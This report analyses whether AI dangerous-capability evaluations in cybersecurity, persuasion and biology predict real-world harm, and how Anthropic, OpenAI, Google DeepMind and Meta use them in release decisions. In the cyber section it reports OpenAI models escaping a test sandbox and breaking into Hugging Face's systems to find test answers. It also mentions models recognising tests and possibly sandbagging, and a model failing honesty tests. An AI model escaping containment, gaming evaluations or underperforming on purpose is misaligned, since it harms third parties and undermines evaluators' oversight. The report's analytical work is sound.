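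OpenAI rates Astra's cyber capabilities as Critical, up from High for its predecessor. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released Astra broadly but held back the model's strongest cyber abilities. At first, only a small group of approved security customers could use GPT-6 Cyber.

Other tests show the same rise. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models against real systems, compares Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* gives older scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system built for the purpose. For outcomes, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) gives Google's counts of newly disclosed flaws and of those that attackers used.

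| Measure | Earlier | Later | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 27% (August 2025) | 76% (November 2025) | 2.8 |
| Irregular's hardest-hit test, 226 challenges | 34 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 86 (GPT-6 Astra) | 2.5 |
| ExploitGym | 32.1% (GPT-5.6 Cyber) | 48.5% (GPT-6 Cyber) | 1.5 |
| Working Linux exploits | 166 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 948 (GPT-6 Cyber) | 5.7 |
| Flaws disclosed per month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) | 2.1 |
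| Exploited flaws per month, Google's count | 10.6 (2025) | 17.6 (January to August 2026) | 1.7 |

Scores and outcomes rose together, but this is weak evidence that the tests predict harm, because nearly everything to do with AI rose in this period and almost any two of these series would correlate. The measured rate of improvement also depends on the test, with ratios from 1.5 to 5.7. Some of that spread is because the rows compare different pairs of models, but an evaluator forecasting attacks would still have to choose a test, and that choice would change the forecast severalfold.

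GPT-6 Cyber can't have affected the outcomes Google counted, because it came out after the months covered by the count. If the access rules hold, it may never contribute much to crime. The model with the highest score would then be among those least used for crime, which would be evidence about OpenAI's vetting but hardly any about ExploitGym.

### A constant share of a doubled total

Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) reports that the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. That was more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks which flaws attackers use, attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

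A steady 1.4% sounds reassuring, but the number of exploited flaws is the share times the total. In round numbers:

2025: 50,000 × 1.4% = 700

2026: 100,000 × 1.4% = 1,400

So attackers were using about twice as many flaws, with six weeks of the year left. The true figure for 2026 is probably higher, because attackers have had little time to exploit flaws that became public in the autumn.

AI may also have changed which flaws attackers exploit. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI had so far helped people find flaws more than it had helped them attack. If AI found all 50,000 of the extra flaws and attackers exploited 1% of them, or 500, the other 900 exploited flaws would come from the remaining 50,000, a share of 1.8%. Attackers would then be exploiting a larger share of conventionally discovered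 flaws than in 2025, and the large number of AI-found flaws would be hiding the increase.

Google's analysts attribute the rise in exploitation to attackers moving quickly on dangerous flaws that are already public, not to a flood of secret ones. They think language models might make this easier, but they haven't shown that models caused the rise.

Even the number of exploited flaws depends heavily on who counts them. Google counted 141 in eight months, or about 18 a month. VulnCheck's share implies about 130 a month, more than seven times as many, so the two must define exploitation differently. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, says Google's count grew by almost 100%, compared with 67% in the table above. A comparison with the same months of 2025 might explain the difference.

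Counts of published exploit code are a worse measure. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, close to the total for all of 2025. The most common reason for rejecting a submission on GitHub, where programmers share code, was that it contained no exploit. A count of the raw submissions would largely measure how much text AI had produced.

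None of these figures measures how much harm AI has caused. A flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one company or 10,000. If criminals only have time to break into so many companies, a wider choice of flaws may change how they get in but not how many victims they have. A recorded flaw can also be good news, since it was already in the software and publication usually comes with a fix. Nobody knows how many flaws attackers would have exploited in 2026 without AI.

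Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing kinds of software. Suppose one year's widely available models are much better than the previous year's at attacking browsers but hardly better at attacking the Linux kernel. If evaluation scores predict harm, attacks on browsers should rise relative to attacks on the kernel. A general increase in crime would affect both and cancel out. Each generation of models would supply several data points instead of one, so researchers could calculate a trial-level R squared for cyber attacks within a few years. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis.

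### Attackers and defenders with the same models

Individual cases show AI's part in an attack more clearly than the totals do. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November, it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same agent against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work in this second campaign, although the agent sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work.

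In these cases AI mostly let a few people do the work of many. The state-backed group could presumably have hired more people instead, so only part of the harm it did was due to the model. The reports also come from a developer monitoring only its own service, so they show that misuse happens but not how often.

CSIS describes how OpenAI's models, during an internal cyber evaluation in July 2026, escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for answers to the test. Developers usually assume that a capability will cause harm only if somebody intends it, but nobody intended harm here. The cheating also made the score less trustworthy, and the evaluation itself caused some of the harm it was supposed to warn about.

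Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Cybersecurity differs from most of biology because defenders use the same abilities as attackers. Mozilla began shipping Firefox fixes soon after OpenAI reported the 81 flaws (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Anthropic and Google also give vetted defenders access to abilities that their public models block.

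A little arithmetic shows how a higher score could go with less harm. Suppose a new model multiplies the number of flaws attackers can find in a program by k, but the program's developers use it to fix a share f of those flaws first. The number left for attackers changes by a factor of

k × (1 − f).

If k is 3 and developers fix 80% of the flaws, attackers have 40% fewer than before. If developers fix only half, attackers have 50% more. The break-even point is when the fraction fixed, f, equals 1 − 1/k, or two thirds in this example. The model's ExploitGym score would be the same in every case.

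This is the case for giving defenders a head start, but a fix protects only the computers it is installed on. A hospital that takes a year to update its computers gets little protection from a fix published this week, and may be worse off, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. To predict harm from a cyber score, an evaluator therefore needs to know how fast organisations install updates, which no test of the model can measure.

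### Persuasion in one conversation

Persuasion experiments are more like drug trials than anything in cybersecurity is, because researchers can randomise people and measure each person's outcome. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a human or an AI.

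Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were the strongest human opponents the models faced on political issues. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat on a neutral subject. The AI models moved it 4.6 points further (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as a person.

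They also tested whether people would act, by letting each participant give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser whose firm had worked for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, more than three times the fundraisers' 6.6 pence.

In these experiments, the number of checkable claims per conversation looks like an excellent surrogate for persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number explained 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. Accurate claims alone explained 75%, so false claims apparently worked too. An evaluator could count the claims in a model's answers without recruiting anybody, and the R squared would be far higher than for progression-free survival in the newer colorectal cancer trials.

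But a change of opinion is itself a proxy for what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, measured both. Conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 points, a large effect. However, the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, and information-heavy conversations, which change opinions most, were less effective at getting people to act. A developer who used claim counts or opinion shifts to identify the model best able to mobilise people could easily choose the wrong one.

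Persuasive effects also fade with time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. After four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to donate.

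### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics for pay. Outside a study, a persuader first has to get someone's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it, and most survey experiments measure only acceptance.

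*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use, with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Opinion moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

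An evaluator who took the 21 points as a forecast for a slanted everyday assistant would have been wrong by a factor of about 20. The two conditions differed in attention as well as secrecy, because the policy was the subject of the whole conversation in one and came up only now and then in the other. The gap therefore doesn't show that secrecy makes persuasion fail. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, so secrecy by itself probably makes persuasion more effective. That experiment deliberately used issues on which AI had already proved persuasive, so its effects are a poor guide to an average issue.

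The smaller effect could still matter more in an election. The effect on a whole population is roughly the share of people reached times the effect on each. Suppose a campaign persuades 2% of voters to have an openly political conversation with its chatbot, while half of voters use an everyday assistant with a hidden slant:

Open campaign: 2% × 21 points = 0.42 points

Hidden slant: 50% × 1 point = 0.50 points

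The shares are invented, and either effect might fade before the vote. But a test that ranked the two dangers by their effect per conversation would still put them in the wrong order, because it would ignore how many people each can reach. A developer with hundreds of millions of users is better placed to know that than an outside evaluator.

Comparisons between models probably carry over to other settings better than effect sizes. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. That order might hold in an everyday assistant, but researchers would have to repeat the eight-week experiment with several models to find out. Until they do, the context of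 use for a persuasion score should include the setting as well as the model.

### From frequent harm to rare catastrophe

Common accidents can be a poor guide to the risk of rare ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had taken its improving injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents, and the precautions that prevent those do little to stop a refinery from exploding.

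Ordinary cybercrime may have little to do with a catastrophic attack. Criminals mostly want money and tend to avoid damage that would bring a government after them, whereas a catastrophic attack would probably come from a state, someone who wanted destruction, or a model acting on its own. A test that perfectly predicted ransom payments might still not measure the ability needed to attack a power grid. Its success would be even weaker evidence that a biology test predicts harm, since causing an epidemic also requires laboratory work.

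Even if small and large attacks had the same causes, the extrapolation would be very uncertain. Losses from many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which the share of incidents at least m times as large as a typical small one is

m^(−a),

where a describes how quickly large incidents become rare. For incidents 1,000 times the typical size, a = 1.3 gives one in about 8,000, a = 1 gives one in 1,000, and a = 0.7 gives one in about 126. A modest error in a, estimated from small incidents, therefore changes the predicted number of catastrophes by a factor of 60 or so.

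AI might also change the exponent a. If models mainly help criminals send more fraudulent emails, small incidents will become more common, but catastrophes may not. If models give small groups abilities that only states had before, a might fall from 1.3 to 1. The number of small incidents could then stay the same while incidents 1,000 times as large became eight times as common, and a developer that tracked only the total number of incidents would miss the increase.

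Evidence from frequent harms is still worth collecting, because some of the steps between a model's capability and real harm are the same. Cybercrime data can show whether users get more out of a model after release than evaluators did before it, how long safeguards last against people with a motive to break them, and how many months pass between a new ability and its first misuse. Poor results on any of these would be a reason to distrust a biology evaluation that relied on the same assumptions. Good results would remove some doubts but not the largest, which is whether anyone both willing and able to cause a catastrophe would get decisive help from a model.

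Medium-sized incidents are the most useful to track. In the power-law example, lowering a from 1.3 to 1 would double the share of incidents at least ten times the typical size, from one in 20 to one in ten. Insurers and governments could detect such a change within a year or two if they recorded the size of each loss and whether the attackers had used AI. Evaluators could then check whether test scores predict medium-sized attacks as well as they predict small ones. If the association weakened as attacks got larger, they would have evidence against relying on the score for the largest attacks.

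## How AI developers now turn results into release decisions

No evidence yet shows at what score a model becomes too dangerous to release, even in cybersecurity, so developers choose the cutoff themselves. The largest developers publish policies with capability thresholds. Most of these thresholds describe what a certain kind of person could do with a model's help. Before a release, staff compare the test results with the threshold and decide whether the model meets it. They then publish their reasons in a document called a system card.

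### Anthropic and the threshold it could not rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used on any earlier model. The relevant capability threshold was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed a release with ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from that threshold. The burden of proof therefore fell on anyone who claimed that the model was too weak to need stronger safeguards.

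Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 drew partly on a small trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. That was about half the fivefold uplift that Anthropic associated with significant extra risk in its threat modelling. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the capability threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for previous models. It therefore added classifiers to block help with such weapons and tightened its protection against theft of the model. This gave Anthropic a rule it could follow, although people can dispute whether being unable to rule out a dangerous capability is a sound reason to restrict a model.

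By 2026 the rule had become less useful. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, it said that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a longer laboratory study, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time the study finished. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

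*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy institute GovAI, describes Anthropic's original policy as a ladder of safety levels. Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The February rewrite dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies heavily on "risk reports", in which the company makes its overall case about the danger from its models. An appendix contains commitments that relate to what competitors do.

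The thresholds remain, but they are now one consideration among several. Biology and chemistry have two. The lower, CB-1, covers known weapons and still refers to people with basic technical backgrounds. The higher, CB-2, covers new weapons and depends on whether a model could replace the very rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and use one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an update to CB-2, so anyone comparing determinations over time has to check which wording applied.

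Anthropic found that both Mythos 5, released in June, and Mythos 5.1, released in September, met CB-1 but not CB-2, though it held the CB-2 conclusion for Mythos 5.1 only "with some uncertainty". Anthropic lists the Virology Capabilities Test among its evaluations for CB-1, whereas the CB-2 finding depends mostly on what experts thought of the model's help.

The Active Site trial used older models and did not rule out a large uplift, so its null result is weak evidence that the CB-1 finding is too cautious. The finding also requires little of Anthropic that it wasn't already doing.

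Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 met only the lower of the two thresholds, but still gave it protections aimed at both. Fable 5.1, the version for the general public, then kept the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

Those safeguards had changed after release. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, because too many stopped harmless requests. It still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The model and its test scores stayed the same. Loosening the safeguards may well have been right, since blocking harmless requests protects nobody. But the public's exposure depended more on a classifier's setting than on either threshold.

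In November, Anthropic released version 5.2 in the same two forms and invited biomedical researchers to apply for Mythos through an expanded vetting programme. Vetting affects who tries to misuse the model, which no capability test covers. CB-1 describes novices, but there is some evidence that trained people might try. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. The report leaves their intentions open, and a few blocked accounts don't show how many others went unnoticed.

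### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. It counts as Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can create a threat from start to finish with laboratory equipment and no human help.

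The High threshold measures the model's help against a baseline of the tools people had in 2021. Keeping this baseline fixed prevents small increases in help from adding up unnoticed over many releases. It also makes the threshold hard to test, because a study run in 2026 cannot give its control group the internet of 2021.

OpenAI first used its High level as a precaution, as Anthropic had done with its own threshold. In August 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology. OpenAI explained that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm but preferred to be careful, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published documents.

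For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, the main question in biology was whether the model had moved from High to Critical capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) therefore separates the evaluations for High from those for Critical. This division is sensible because testing whether a model can troubleshoot a standard procedure reveals little about whether it can help an expert invent something. Once a model is rated High, better scores on the High evaluations don't change its rating.

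OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at life scientists, lists two kinds of tests. Some cover laboratory protocols and troubleshooting in virology. Others require the model to make predictions about biology, such as how a change to a protein affects its function.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, read the results as slightly worse than the previous model's on the High tests and slightly better on the Critical ones. He thought the model probably did not deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he was not confident. One reason for uncertainty is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and could therefore deliberately do badly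 on tests.

The evidence about the Critical level is still thin. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several new tests that OpenAI calls exploratory. In one, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not yet made public, so the model could not have memorised them. With so few results, a model that predicted 15 correctly would have a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 89%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

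In another test, an outside company, Sequitur Research, asked the model to plan and run weeks of simulated laboratory work, in which it had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms and recover from its own mistakes. This is close to the part of the Critical threshold about working without human help. But OpenAI has not decided what result would be concerning, so no score on this test could have automatically triggered the Critical rating.

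OpenAI also gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version of the model without safeguards and asked them to look for ideas for new threats. They found it weak at combining known biology into anything creative. This is only partly reassuring, because the experts were told to use short, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialised knowledge might, while the Critical threshold concerns what an expert could do with the model. A test meant to support "not Critical" would have had them try as hard as they could to get such ideas from the model.

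Cybersecurity is different because evaluators can safely observe what the threshold describes. According to OpenAI, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level instruction. OpenAI at first could not rule this out for Astra and later rated Astra Critical, and GPT-6 Cyber's exploits for Firefox and Linux are examples of the ability itself. Evaluators still have to judge what counts as "many" and "hardened", whereas in biology they have to judge whether success on paper would become success in a laboratory.

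A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to these thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Such tests have become a large part of the evidence. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the sections on alignment and model monitoring fill about 50 pages before the dangerous capability assessment begins.

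### How SecureBio's tests changed GPT-6.2

The clearest recent case of an outside evaluation changing a release concerned safeguards. On 26 October, SecureBio received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra. One had no biology safeguards, another had been trained to refuse dangerous requests but ran without the separate classifiers, and the others had all the safeguards the public version would have.

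The capability results gave OpenAI little reason to change its plans. On a task that involves getting dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' checks, the version without safeguards scored 69.8%, below the previous model's 72.8%. On another, in which an agent rebuilds published AI tools for biology from the scientific papers, its scores ranged from 77.9% to 106.6%, so some rebuilt tools did better than the originals.

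SecureBio gave the DNA-screening task to the version that should have refused by itself, but it refused only 2.1% of requests. Earlier models had refused every such request with their classifiers off. This version sometimes swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, but the methods it described could still have worked on the original sequence.

SecureBio reported this on 30 October. On 6 November OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

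The public could not have gotten this help simply by asking, because the classifiers blocked every request in the test from the start. The repair matters if someone gets past the classifiers or if OpenAI switches them off for approved customers. Suppose a classifier misses one dangerous request in 100. If the model refuses only 2% of the requests that reach it, almost one in 100 still succeeds. If it refuses 99%, one in 10,000 succeeds, provided the two layers fail independently. They probably don't, since a trick that gets past one may also get past the other, but the second layer would still help a good deal.

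This kind of finding is much easier to act on than a capability score. A refusal test observes the product's behavior directly, so nobody had to argue about what the result meant, and OpenAI could correct the fault within a week. The test still doesn't show how the model would respond to a determined attacker who rephrases the request 50 times.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines its biological threshold by harm. A model reaches the threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This definition is closer to real-world harm than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but it is harder to apply because expected harm depends on how many people would try and how often they would succeed. DeepMind's staff have to estimate both using scenarios of how an attack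 might unfold.

DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the real one to allow for error. In August 2025 it decided that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough knowledge of some stages of weapons development to trigger the alert, and it added safeguards while it continued to investigate. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in an older cybersecurity test but none of the 13 in a newer one. DeepMind concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold but not the real one. The older test was nearly saturated, so DeepMind could hardly have made that distinction with it alone.

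DeepMind's framework also has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025 and deals with it through its usage rules. The same persuasion result could therefore count towards a release decision at DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

### Decisions that nobody can take back

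When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, so the release amounts to the model without safeguards, plus whatever people later do to it. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, starts with a list of catastrophic scenarios. Meta commits not to release a model that would give significant uplift towards one of them, and to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one if it can't reduce the risk.

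Meta had published its Llama 3.1 models the year before, after a trial in which pairs of people spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack with or without the model. The trial found no significant uplift, but Meta could not withdraw the weights if a larger study later found some.

In August 2025, OpenAI retrained its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. Its researchers concluded that even this version fell short of the company's "High" capability threshold. They also checked whether the retrained model would advance what openly available models could do in biology, and found that existing ones came close to matching it on most tests.

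gpt-oss-120b added little compared with rival open models, but OpenAI's own High threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and the model would have added more compared with those. The comparison with rival models shows what one company's release decision changes, while the comparison with 2021 tools shows how far the total danger has risen.

### Which links have tests behind them

The table divides the reasoning behind these decisions into what developers tested, what they or their experts judged, and what they had to assume. Developers rarely list their assumptions, so the last column is an interpretation.

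| Developer | Tested | Judged | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Scores on questions and agent tasks; uplift on written plans in 2025 | Whether the model could replace rare expertise | Good plans would carry over to real work about as well as the experts think |
| OpenAI, biology | Scores; simulated laboratory work; refusals | Whether an expert could develop a new threat with the model | Simulation resembles a laboratory; the model tried its best |
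| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Working exploits in real software | Whether enough well-defended systems are vulnerable | Vetting keeps the strongest abilities from attackers |
| Google DeepMind | Scores, compared with an alert threshold | How much the expected harm would rise | The alert comes early enough to act on |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Uplift on written plans | How good the plans were | An effect too small for the trial to detect would not matter; later retraining would add little |

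The weakest step in the reasoning from test results to release decisions differs between fields. In biology, developers mostly rely on judgement for anything that requires laboratory work. Cyber evaluators can test the practical steps of an attack on real software, but must then make assumptions about who gets access. None of these developers publishes an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack with its model, although all their release decisions depend on that number.

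### Two outside criticisms

Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 determination agreed with Anthropic that the model probably does not meet CB-2, but they thought the evidence was too shallow for stronger models. The judgement may have depended on fewer than ten experts, and on only three for chemical weapons. A group that small can easily miss a dangerous kind of help from the model. If each expert independently has a 20% chance of noticing it, three experts will all miss it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and ten will all miss it about one time in ten.

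The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in an automated test of RNA sequence design. The model had a budget of a million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes), which cost about $50 at Anthropic's public prices. Human participants had two to three hours, which would cost $300 to $750 at the reviewers' figure of $150 to $250 an hour for scientists' pay. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources. Cost is a crude way to compare a person with a model, but Anthropic could settle the question by running the test with larger budgets and publishing how the score changes.

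The reviewers' most serious complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic had checked the finding. The company gave third parties a near-final version of the model to test for other dangers, such as acting without authorisation, but reported no such check for biology or chemistry. Anthropic does not appear to have replied in public. It says that since April its policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, to request external review of risk reports. The reviewers wanted something similar for every major release, before the company decides whether to release the model.

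The other criticism is about how companies define the thresholds. Anthropic needs evidence that a model could support the whole path to a new weapon to conclude that it has crossed CB-2, but only needs to point to one missing step to conclude that it hasn't. Since nobody can ethically test the whole path, uncertain cases tend to end up as "not crossed" even when everyone acts in good faith.

Suppose a weapon requires five steps, and experts think a model has an 80% chance of being good enough at each. If the steps are independent, the chance that it is good enough at all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A developer could then accurately report that the model has "probably not crossed" the threshold, which looks like a pass even though there is a one-in-three chance that the model has a very dangerous ability.

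The proposed remedy adds warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on things a company can measure, such as how quickly people finish a task with the model or how much an expert has to correct its work. The company would announce in advance which result triggers which safeguard, so incomplete evidence would still lead to some precautions. DeepMind's alert thresholds already do some of this, which suggests the idea is workable. Anthropic also chose stronger protections for Mythos 5 than its finding required, but no rule obliged it to.

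Warning levels would be public before the results came in, which would make it harder for a company to explain away an inconvenient score. But they would not remove the underlying uncertainty. An evaluator would still have to choose what speed or number of corrections counts as a warning, without data on how either relates to harm, and a level set too low would needlessly restrict useful models.

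### What laws and voluntary commitments require

GovAI points out that company policies like these were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Most of the legal duties are therefore to have a policy, follow it and report on it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and judge whether a model has reached them. It does not prescribe a test or a pass mark. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, these developers must summarise their assessments of such risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

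The only commitments at the federal level are voluntary ones, which AI companies made in an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later. An auditor can check that a company ran the tests it promised and followed its own rules, but a company could pass such an audit even if its tests don't predict real-world harm.

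The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta declined. Signatories must elicit a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and normally bring in independent evaluators. The code suggests 20 working days as adequate for most evaluations. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15, including the wait for a corrected version.

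The code also requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning their results should hold outside the test. This requirement is closer than anything in SB 53 to the question a drug regulator asks about a surrogate. The code does not specify how much evidence is enough. For biology, a developer could currently offer little beyond the two small sets of laboratory data from Cambridge and Los Alamos.

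## When a result justifies restriction and when it justifies release

A developer may release a model because it scored low, or restrict one because it scored high, and these two decisions need different evidence.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A low score supports release only if a dangerous model would rarely score low. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), this requires that evaluators have thought of every route to harm an attacker could find, that success on the test is necessary for success at the dangerous task, and that evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

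The assumption that models show their full ability in tests is getting harder to defend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

A high score needs much less support to justify restriction than a low score needs to justify release. Poor elicitation can't produce a falsely high score, because a model that completes a task without having memorised the answer can do that task. One route to harm is also enough, so it doesn't matter if the evaluators overlooked others. It remains uncertain whether success on the test would lead to harm in the world. An evaluator who thinks this fairly unlikely may still have good reason to restrict the model, if restricting a harmless model does far less damage than releasing a dangerous one. A low score is reassuring only if somebody has checked that the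 test would have detected the capability.

### An invented example

Suppose that 10% of new models would give attackers serious uplift, and call these models dangerous. A test gives a high score to 95% of dangerous models and a low score to 60% of safe ones. All the numbers are invented. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 5 | 540 | 0.9% |
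| High score | 95 | 360 | 21% |
| All models | 100 | 900 | 10% |

If weak elicitation causes the test to catch only 60% of dangerous models, 40 dangerous models score low instead of five. Then 40 of the 580 low-scoring models are dangerous, or 6.9%, which is not much better than the 10% the developer started with. The developer can't tell from a low score alone which case applies.

To turn these percentages into decisions, the developer has to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the standard rule, which is the same for a factory process as for an AI model. Approve if the probability of failure is no higher than

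cost of a false rejection ÷ (cost of a false acceptance + cost of a false rejection).

If releasing a dangerous model does 50 times as much harm as restricting a safe one, the developer should restrict any model whose probability of being dangerous is above 1/51, or about 2%. It should therefore release a model that scores low on the good test (0.9%). It should restrict a model that scores low on the weak test (6.9%) or high on the good test (21%), even though about four out of five high scores on the good test are false alarms.

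Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* makes a similar argument about Claude Opus 4. It finds no strong evidence in the evaluations that language models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but considers Anthropic's precautions largely justified because the danger was plausible.

In the example, the high score doesn't change the decision, because at 10% restriction was already worthwhile before the test. The test is useful because a low score can justify a release that would otherwise be too risky.

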